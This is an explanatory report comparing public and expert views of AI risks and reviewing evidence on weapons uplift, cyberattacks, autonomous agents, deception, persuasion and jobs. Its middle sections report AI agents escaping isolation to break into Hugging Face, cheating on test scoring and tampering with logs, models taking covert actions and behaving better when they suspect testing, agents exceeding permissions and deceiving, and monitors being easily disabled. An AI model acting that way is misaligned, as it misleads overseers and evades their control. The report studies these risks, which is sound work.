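Biological attacks have been rare partly because few people have both the desire and the skill to carry one out. An AI system that supplies some of the skill could increase that number, even if nobody becomes more malicious. Safety researchers worry about biology in particular because a pathogen can spread by itself, so one successful attack by a small group could kill a great many people.

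Trials of weapons uplift usually give one group an AI system and another group only the internet, then compare their work. Anthropic described such a trial when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using the model with its safeguards removed scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help.

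*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with access to AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of those four.

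Both trials measure what people can write down. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI. The tasks stood in for more dangerous work. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

This trial is the best evidence that AI advice doesn't easily turn into laboratory skill, but it is weaker than it looks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a real difference. On one of the easier tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, but the gap was slightly too small to rule out chance. Across all tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The systems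 they tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones are far more capable.

None of these trials closely resembled a real attack. They didn't test trained teams with months to work, who might gain more from AI than novices do, or less because they already know most of what it could tell them. Together, the trials make it likely that AI helps people plan an attack, but they don't show how much it helps them carry one out.

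The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, because an attacker can do everything at a computer. Slattery told Burnham that coding and hacking are among the areas where AI is improving fastest, and that most modern infrastructure depends on software. He said AI may enable people to hack who could not before, and may help existing hackers work faster or better.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and said that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also falsely reported obtaining some information, so the attackers had to check its results. This account comes from the company whose product was misused. The case also involved espionage, and stealing files is much easier than causing mass harm.

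### Autonomous action

When an AI agent works for hours or days without a person approving each step, a mistake can spread through many more steps before anyone notices and stops it. A developer may also run thousands of copies at once, and a fault they share may show up in all of them together. Safety researchers fear that a system with enough access could do serious damage this way while pursuing a goal its developers never intended, and that it might resist being stopped.

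For years the evidence for this came mostly from contrived experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, went to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unauthorized shared message board to coordinate an attack lasting several days.

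About 1,200 agents used the board, although OpenAI had placed them in separate environments that were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive, as far as the investigators could tell, was to learn how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the results, partly by trying to tamper with logs.

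The case is worrying partly because the agents' goal was petty. Training had presumably taught them to score well, and an outside company's computers held information that might help. They did not need any wish to harm people or gain power. Safety researchers have long argued that a system could do harm as a by-product of pursuing an ordinary goal, and here hundreds of agents did so together, despite a barrier meant to keep them apart.

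There are reasons to be cautious about drawing conclusions from this break-in. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so they were already trying to break into systems, and agents doing office work might behave differently. At least one agent refused to take part after reasoning that the activity was malicious. A break-in at one company is also far less serious than mass harm.

The investigation was also short, with the three investigators spending a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The Decoder lists questions that METR thinks a full inquiry should answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR expects such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

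Safety researchers also fear autonomous action in AI research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive faster than people can test it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models, up to and including Claude Opus 4.6, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this claim. The lack of adequate support isn't itself evidence that the risk is high. In a post introducing the review, METR (2026) wrote that it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

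### Deception

Deception can make every other danger harder to detect. Developers test a model to help decide whether it is safe, and they rely on its own reports of what it has done. If the model behaves well only when it is being tested, or gives a false account of its work, developers may release a dangerous system believing it is safe. Safety researchers therefore worry more about losing the ability to find out what a system would do than about any particular lie.

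In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models took "covert actions", such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. Across 26 evaluations, OpenAI's o3 did so 13% of the time. After training to discourage covert actions, the rate fell to 0.4%.

Some of this improvement may come from the model recognizing the test. The trained model was more likely to state in its reasoning that it was being tested, and the researchers found that models take fewer covert actions when they believe this. The original 13% may also overstate how often the model acts covertly in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the situations to tempt it, and ordinary users might seldom create anything similar.

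Evidence from daily use avoids both problems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The study examined whether the agents these companies use internally might start running without their developer's knowledge or permission. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-written summary of the study, counts 44 incidents, 25 of which involved both deception and an agent going beyond what it was allowed to do. It also reports that agents cheated in at least 16% of their successes on hard tasks.

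Incidents come to light because something went wrong, so finding deception in 25 out of 44 doesn't show how often agents deceive people in general. According to the same summary, no company found clear evidence of agents seeking power over the long term. The deception seems to have served short-term ends, such as finishing a task or hiding a shortcut, as did the attempts to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face case. It is disputed whether more capable systems would limit themselves to such ends. The summary also reports that testers found simple ways to disable or trick the companies' monitoring systems, and a deceptive agent might find them too.

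In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support the earlier rating. METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to make the models trustworthy.

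METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, the main protection against deceptive systems in mid-2026 will disappear as models improve.

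### How much the experts disagree

Weapons and cyberattacks led the Delphi panel's list of top concerns, but only 27% of panelists chose them. Each panelist could choose up to three of 24 risks, so random choices would have given each risk at most 12.5%, about half that share.

This may be partly because "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" overlap, which could have split the votes of panelists who feared AI-designed weapons. But at most 48% of panelists chose either category, which is less than a majority.

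Panelists' typical estimates of severity clustered around "substantial" harm, but they gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. They disagreed less about cybercrime, which has a history they can use as a starting point, than about dangerous capabilities, power centralization and AI pursuing its own goals, which have no such record.

In their comments on AI pursuing its own goals, panelists disagreed even about whether AI systems have goals. One panelist expected that by 2030 the best models could complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours, and so could mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Others replied that AI systems have no real goals, and that any harm would come from human values built into the model.

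They wrote this in the fall of 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, and some might answer differently now. But the break-in would probably not settle the argument. One side could point to hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack nobody had ordered, and the other could reply that the agents were only pursuing a score, as people had told them to.

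## How far apart are the two groups when asked the same questions?

When asked the same questions about AI, the public is usually more worried than AI experts, but both groups put most dangers in a similar order. Where the published figures allow a check, the two rankings mostly correlate at about 0.7. The groups differ most on three subjects. The public ranks job loss higher, experts rank bias and inequality higher, and the public considers human extinction more likely than most AI experts do. The difference over extinction is the opposite of what the popular account suggests, though few of the experts in these surveys are likely to be safety researchers.

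### Misinformation, jobs and bias

For the largest comparison, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 US-based AI experts between August and October. They found the experts by listing authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, ranging from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to the AI in Finance Summit New York. They emailed nearly 8,000 people, and about one in eight answered. Two thirds of the expert respondents worked at universities and 40% were students, so many were early in their careers.

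Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) gives both groups' answers to a question about seven concerns. The table combines the people who were "extremely" and "very" concerned.

| Concern | Public | Public's rank | Experts | Experts' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI impersonating people | 78% | 1 | 65% | 2 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 2 | 59% | 3 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 3 | 70% | 1 |
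| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 4 | 52% | 5 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 5 | 37% | 6 |
| Job loss | 56% | 6 | 25% | 7 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 7 | 55% | 4 |

On average, 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned about each item. Two thirds of that 11-point difference comes from the items on job loss and human connection. The groups were equally concerned about bias, and the experts were slightly more concerned about inaccurate information.

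The public was far more concerned than the experts about job loss. The gap was 31 points, and the public was four times as likely to be "extremely" concerned (28% against 7%). Yet job loss ranked sixth of seven for the public and seventh for the experts, so a large gap between the groups doesn't show what worries the public most.

A rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. The usual one, Spearman's, starts by squaring the difference between each concern's two ranks. Bias contributes 9 because the groups rank it three places apart, inaccurate information contributes 4, and the other five concerns contribute 1 each, for a total of 18. The formula multiplies this total by 6, divides by n(n² − 1), where n is the number of concerns, and subtracts the result from 1. The correlation is therefore 1 − 108/336, or 0.68.

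This correlation is only approximate. The public's last four concerns lie within three points of each other, and the survey's margin of error is 1.6 points, so their true order is uncertain. Depending on that order, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.54 to 0.89. With only seven items, two random orders would agree this closely about one time in 20.

The two groups' rankings were also similar on another set of questions from the same surveys. Both groups said how they expected AI to affect ten areas of American life over the next 20 years, with each person answering for five. When the areas are ranked by how many people in each group expected a negative effect, the rank correlation between the groups is 0.71. Both groups had elections, news and personal relationships in the top three and medical care last.

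In some areas, the experts were more pessimistic than the public. More of them expected AI to harm elections (61% against 50%), news (56% against 51%) and the environment (38% against 25%). The two groups' rankings differed most on the environment, which came fourth for the experts and ninth for the public. This may be partly because 30% of the public answered "not sure" about the environment, compared with 5% of the experts. Many people may not have heard much about AI's energy use, at least in 2024.

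The groups disagreed about how AI will affect jobs as well as how much to worry about it. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over 20 years. The disagreement was smaller for some occupations. In both groups, 73% expected fewer cashiers, but 62% of the experts and 33% of the public expected fewer truck drivers.

### Weapons, loss of control and extinction

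None of the seven concerns is about weapons, offensive speech, AI acting on its own, or AI deceiving the people who oversee it. (Impersonation involves deceiving people, but usually because a person has told the AI to do it.) A respondent who worried most about weapons, as many of Saeri and colleagues' panelists did, couldn't say so here. The comparison is useful for misinformation and jobs, but it can't show whether safety researchers and the public fear different things.

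The closest question in those surveys was whether AI will cause "major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Pew Research Center reports that 35% of the public thought this extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of the experts. Among the experts, 46% thought it unlikely, compared with 18% of the public. "Major harm" could mean anything from a plane crash to the end of civilization, so it is hard to know what respondents had in mind.

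Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked about more specific disasters. In October 2023, they surveyed 396 registered US voters and 118 experts, whom they defined as people who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences in the previous three years. Everyone rated 18 risks, including terrorists using AI to create a biological or chemical weapon (a clear case of weapons uplift), major cyberattacks, threats to privacy, job disruption and human extinction. For each risk, people estimated how likely it was to happen in the next "decade or two", from 0% to 100%, and rated the severity of its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic.

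Voters rated these disasters as a little more likely than experts did, and a good deal worse. The study reports the differences as regression coefficients of 0.31 for likelihood and 0.65 for impact, probably in log-odds, the usual unit for the kind of regression it describes. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a coefficient of 0.31 multiplies the odds by about 1.36. If experts gave a risk a 50% chance, which is odds of 1, voters would give it odds of 1.36, or about 58%. The coefficient for impact would move a risk nearly two thirds of the way from "moderate" to "major".

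The two groups largely agreed on which kinds of risk are likely and which are severe. Both considered existential risks (extinction, the collapse of civilization and an AI dictatorship) much less likely than the other risks but much more harmful if they happened.

But voters rated misuse, which covers terrorism and cyberattacks, as more harmful relative to the other risks than experts did (an extra 0.60), and as more likely (an extra 0.32). They also rated existential risks as more likely, with a coefficient of 0.66. By the same arithmetic, if an expert estimated 10%, a voter would estimate about 18%. These differences are the opposite of what we would expect if the public worried mainly about everyday harms and experts mainly about weapons and runaway systems.

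The extra gap in the likelihood of misuse is about twice its standard error, so it is only just distinguishable from chance. Voters who thought misuse likely also tended to expect AI to cause geopolitical conflict and a financial meltdown, while experts' ratings of these risks were less closely related. Some voters may therefore have been expressing general pessimism about AI rather than a specific fear of terrorists.

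The experts may not be typical either. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 researchers and offered each a $50 gift card for about ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% completed the survey. They note that those who did may have been unusually concerned or unconcerned. They also recruited experts worldwide but voters only from the United States, so nationality may explain some of the difference.

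Brauner and colleagues, whose survey covered 71 possible developments, found a similar difference in Germany. People said whether each development would happen within ten years, on a six-point scale that the study converts to run from −100 ("will not happen") to +100 ("will happen"). These are the average answers for nine of the developments that people generally regarded as bad:

| Within ten years | Experts | Public |
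|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | +91 | +68 |
| AI favors certain groups of people | +67 | +13 |
| AI controls which messages people receive | +65 | +52 |
| AI divides society | +44 | +42 |
| AI determines warfare | +40 | +24 |
| AI makes people lonely | −22 | +26 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | +18 |
| AI regards humans as a threat | −47 | −12 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

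The experts thought AI destroying humanity was the least likely of all 71 developments. The public also leaned towards thinking it would not happen, but far less firmly. They thought AI was more likely to destroy humanity within ten years (−20) than to create many jobs (−31) or help people have better relationships (−46).

Each person rated only 15 of the 71 developments, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. With so few experts, a gap of less than about 25 or 30 points on a single development could easily be due to chance. The gaps for extinction, loss of control, loneliness and favoritism are all well above that, but the gap for warfare is not.

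The public's averages also lie in a narrower band than the experts'. People who have no idea whether something will happen tend to answer near the middle of a scale, which raises the average for unlikely events and lowers it for likely ones. That could explain part of the gap over extinction and why the public rated criminal misuse lower than the experts did. But it can't explain the gap over control, because guessing would only pull the public's average towards zero, and that average is on the other side of zero from the experts'.

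In all three surveys, the public considers catastrophe more likely than AI experts do. The surveys used different questions, were run in two countries, and recruited their experts in different ways, so the gap is probably not a quirk of one sample. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that their results cannot show who is right. The experts could be complacent about a technology they help to build, or voters could be reacting to frightening subjects such as terrorism.

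### Which group is more worried overall?

The public is much more pessimistic than experts on general questions about AI. McClain and colleagues found that 51% of the public and 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of experts.

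*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found a gap of similar size in a 2025 survey. Of the 212 members of the public surveyed, 83% had a negative view of AI's present effect on society, compared with 46% of the 76 practitioners. Practitioners were people who said they worked on AI in universities or companies and rated their own knowledge of it at 3 or more out of 5. The two groups were closer on AI's longer-term effect, which 77% of the public and 51% of practitioners viewed negatively.

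The gap narrowed to 26 points on the longer-term question, partly because the people who build these systems expected things to get worse. Both groups worried about similar areas, and information integrity, meaning whether people can rely on what they read and see, drew the most negative views.

These percentages are weak evidence about the population as a whole. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a website where people exchange survey responses. Most were European, more than half were Millennials, and 30% of the "public" worked in technology outside AI. Both groups were more pessimistic than the American ones, with only 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners viewing AI's long-term effect favorably. People with strong objections to AI may have been more likely to take the survey.

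People's answers to a general question about AI's effect depend on both how much harm and how much good they expect. An expert may be as worried about fraud as a member of the public but more hopeful about medicine, and so give a more positive answer overall. The German survey covers both good and bad developments, so it can be used to separate the two expectations.

On average across all 71 developments, the experts in Brauner and colleagues' study saw less risk than the public did (19 against 35, on the scale from −100 to +100) and much more benefit (15 against −5). But both groups considered 20 of the developments clearly bad, with an average value of −25 or lower. For these 20, the two groups gave similar average ratings for risk (46 among experts and 49 among the public) and likelihood (14 among experts and 16 among the public).

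This calculation probably makes the groups look more alike than they are, because it leaves out developments that the public disliked and experts did not mind much, such as AI deciding who gets a loan. It also leaves out job losses, which the experts were neutral about on average. Still, a good part of the overall gap seems to come from the experts' greater hopes for AI and from disagreement about whether some changes would be bad at all.

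Another choice of experts can even reverse the gap. Imagining the Digital Future, a research center at Elon University in North Carolina, asked a nationally representative sample of US adults and an international group of technology experts how AI would affect various parts of life by 2040. It published the eight areas that most worried each group. Seven areas appear on both lists:

| Area | Public expecting more harm than good | Experts expecting more harm than good |
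|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 66% | 79% |
| Employment opportunities | 55% | 43% |
| Politics and elections | 51% | 67% |
| Relationships with others | 46% | 46% |
| Basic human rights | 41% | 54% |
| Civility in society | 40% | 52% |
| Wealth inequality | 37% | 70% |

The experts were more negative in five of the seven areas, and on average 59% of them expected more harm than good, compared with 48% of the public. The center calls its canvassing of experts "non-scientific", so these figures don't represent AI experts in general. But they show that a group of experts can be more pessimistic than the public even if it doesn't consist only of safety researchers.

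### Where the order differs

The rank correlation between the public and the experts for the seven areas in the Elon comparison is exactly zero, but only because of two areas. The public ranked employment second and wealth inequality last, and the experts ranked them the other way around. The correlation for the other five areas is 0.7.

The correlation of zero is also unreliable because the center published only the top eight areas for each group. This leaves out areas that worried only one group, which would lower the correlation, and areas that worried neither, which would raise it.

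The experts' answers are a little surprising because employment and inequality are closely related. Perhaps they expected AI to leave most people in work but send most of the profits to a few companies and investors. Members of the public may have been thinking first about their own pay, and people can expect to lose their jobs without having a view on how wealth is distributed.

In the German survey, the two groups' likelihood ratings have a correlation of 0.73 across good and bad developments. The rank correlation is also 0.73 among the 20 developments that both groups considered clearly bad, so their agreement extends to the dangers. The two groups agreed even more closely about how good or bad each of the 71 developments would be, with a correlation of 0.86.

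The two groups' ratings of how likely extinction is differ by 56 points, but their rankings of it are similar. Among the 20 bad developments, extinction came last for the experts and 18th for the public. Loss of control came 16th for the experts and 12th for the public. The German public was less willing than the experts to rule out these two dangers, but did not consider them the most likely ones from AI.

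By contrast, the largest difference in ranking among those 20 concerned unfairness: experts ranked AI favoring certain groups of people as second most likely, while the public ranked it 13th. Bias also showed the largest difference in the American concern rankings, where experts placed it fourth and the public placed it last. In the Elon comparison, inequality tied with employment for the largest difference. These items are not quite the same, and each result has its own weakness. The American experts, for example, included people from two conferences on the ethics and fairness of AI, who may have raised the figure for bias. Still, experts placed these concerns higher than the public did in all three comparisons, although people often describe bias as a public concern that specialists neglect in favor of more dramatic dangers.

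One possible reason is that bias is hard to see from outside. A job applicant rejected by a biased system usually learns only that she didn't get the job, while a researcher can run thousands of applications through the system and compare the results. The experts may also have been thinking of bias as a technical property of models, while the public was thinking of discrimination as a social problem with many causes besides AI.

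Job loss is the clearest case of the public ranking a danger higher than experts do, but the two groups' rankings differed widely only in the Elon comparison. In the American concern rankings they differed by one place, and the German experts thought the destruction of many jobs was at least as likely as the public did.

The two groups are close on misinformation, both in how much it concerns them and in where they rank it. The American experts ranked inaccurate information first and the public ranked it third, and large majorities of both were highly concerned about it. A developer who decided to work on factual errors and fakes could cite either group in support.

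The groups also agree on some policy questions. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, more than half of the voters and more than half of the machine-learning researchers thought that international bodies should manage the risks of advanced AI, though voters were more likely to want slower development. In the American surveys, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than too much.

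The surveys with known dates had finished by the end of 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the other alarming news of 2026, so opinion in either group may have moved since. A new survey of different experts could not easily show this, because the differences between the two samples might be larger than any change in opinion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that asking the same panel repeatedly, as the Forecasting Research Institute does, may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise. Asking a panel of the public the same questions on the same dates would show whether the two groups are moving closer together.

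### What about safety researchers?

None of these five comparisons gives separate results for safety researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed authors from general machine-learning conferences. Brauner and colleagues wrote to their own academic contacts and to people who had recently published AI papers, and asked them to pass the survey on. McClain and colleagues drew their experts from 21 conferences, none of which is named as an AI safety conference. Some safety researchers surely took part, since many of them publish at the large machine-learning conferences, but the averages mostly reflect the views of people who do other work.

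This matters most for extinction. In Field's small survey, safety researchers took catastrophic risks much more seriously than academics and industry staff did. If that is true more widely, the public's estimates of catastrophe may be closer to those of safety researchers than to those of other AI experts. The popular account that treats the public and safety researchers as opposites would then be wrong about extinction, the danger safety researchers are best known for.

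How the two groups differ on weapons is less clear. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common top concern among Saeri and colleagues' specialists, while harmful weapons came 12th of 15 in YouGov's survey of the American public. The difference in order looks real, but the specialists picked their top three from a list, while YouGov's respondents rated each item separately. The voters in the 2023 comparison took terrorist misuse more seriously than machine-learning researchers did. The public may be more worried about weapons than people who build AI systems but less worried than people who study their risks.

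Measuring the gap would require giving safety researchers and a representative sample of the public the same list of dangers, including those each group is supposed to care about. None of the lists in these five comparisons covers all of these dangers. The list of 18 risks in the 2023 survey comes closest. It includes weapons uplift, information warfare and disruption of the labor market, but not offensive speech or an AI system deceiving its overseers.

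## Is the public mistaken about the facts?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 does not show that the public is badly wrong about misinformation, job loss or offensive speech. AI systems give many wrong answers, and employers seem to be hiring fewer young people for work that AI can do. Fears of mass persuasion look exaggerated so far, but many experts share them. The public and most AI experts differ widely on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and nobody can yet check either group's estimates against events.

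If factual error explains the gap between the public and the experts, the public should be wrong about the subjects on which they differ. Job loss is a better test of this than misinformation, which worries both groups about equally. In the 2024 American surveys, the public was far more concerned about job loss than AI experts were.

### Wrong answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle the news. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Serious problems with sources affected 31% of answers, but only 20% had major errors of accuracy,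 such as invented details or outdated information.

The journalists worked for organizations that compete with chatbots for an audience, so they may have graded the answers strictly. The chatbots were also improving. In the EBU study, the BBC found significant problems in 37% of answers, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (Full Fact, 2026) found that many of the answers were reliable, and that no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods behind some of the more sensitive political questions. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Such mistakes could lead someone to miss out on a benefit they are entitled to. Chatbots did worse on fake images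 and false claims that were circulating online, and several gave misinformation about these even after Full Fact had published articles on them.

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with that of whatever people would use instead. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots did better. They debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The search engines failed to challenge them in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%.

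That comparison is rough, because NPR counted a search as a failure only if the relevant links on the first page contained only false information. Google also objected that few people ask such questions, which would mean that most users see fewer falsehoods than the test suggests.

The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. These failures may matter more than the chatbots' errors, because people see the summaries without choosing to consult an AI. Only about 10% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used chatbots for news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

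Chatbots also make more mistakes about stories that fact-checkers haven't addressed. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that no fact-checker had. Chatbots' answers about breaking news are therefore likely to contain more errors than average.

The public is right that wrong answers are common, since a fifth of the chatbots' answers about the news contained major errors as recently as 2025. It is harder to tell whether people overrate the severity of these errors, because the tests did not measure what readers did with the answers.

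### Deliberate persuasion

Propaganda differs from a wrong answer because somebody is using AI to change people's minds. In experiments, AI is very good at this.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI system or a human. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and could choose the issues. The AI systems moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, an AI system was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

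The AI systems seem to have won by producing more material. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied. This supports the public's fear that people will be unable to tell what is true.

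Other experiments have also found that AI can persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, March 2026) reported that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

But most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants had also volunteered for a study and typically spent 14 minutes in conversation, which is more attention than most voters give a political message.

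Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday conditions. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

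Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force users into a political argument.

A one-point effect would still matter across a whole electorate, because moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the margin by two points, enough to decide a close election. But to do this, someone would have to control the chatbots that nearly everyone uses and keep the campaign secret for weeks. A chatbot that raised politics more often might persuade more people, but they would also be more likely to notice.

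AI persuasion has also been hard to find in real campaigns. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied.

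The low reply rate is better evidence than the election result, because it directly measures whether voters paid attention. The election result is weak evidence because many other things affect how people vote, and the Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements.

None of these studies covers deepfakes used for fraud or humiliation, although deepfakes were the public's top concern in YouGov's survey. A faked phone call can succeed by briefly fooling one frightened parent, whereas a political advertisement has to change the minds of thousands of strangers who are barely paying attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. We can therefore infer little about how often AI deceives people from evidence that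 it rarely persuades voters.

People who expect AI propaganda to change many minds soon are probably overestimating how likely that is. They may not be overestimating how severe it would be, because an AI campaign that decided a national election would do serious harm. "Disinformation and influence" was also the third most common top concern among Saeri and colleagues' specialists. If this fear is mistaken, the specialists are making the same mistake, so it cannot explain why the public and specialists disagree.

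### Job loss

Total employment shows little sign of damage from AI. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). In the same month, the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, as EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports.

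Few workers believe they have already lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that YouGov ran for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of the American workforce would still be around five million people. The 3% also leaves out people whom a company would have hired if it had not started using AI, because they have no way of knowing this.

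Most of the harm to employment may fall on young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones.

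The 19% gap compares young workers in more exposed occupations with those in less exposed ones, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the more exposed group lost their jobs. Suppose each group started with 100 young workers. If the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19% gap would leave the more exposed group with 89. If the less exposed group grew to 123, the more exposed group would still have about 100. The researchers found that the gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people and is concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaces human tasks. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

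The gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025. Their November 2025 version put it at 16%, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. AI may not be the whole cause, because the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in these payroll records than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

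Studies in France and Germany have found something similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026) reports that French employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work. Companies that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from other companies in total employment. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from the ifo Institute, an economic research body, also reports that employment in Germany is falling among young people starting out in occupations exposed to AI, while overall employment is stable.

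*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) seems to contradict this. Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when many graduates are looking for their first job. Unemployment had not jumped compared with previous summers, nor had it risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking did not change the conclusion.

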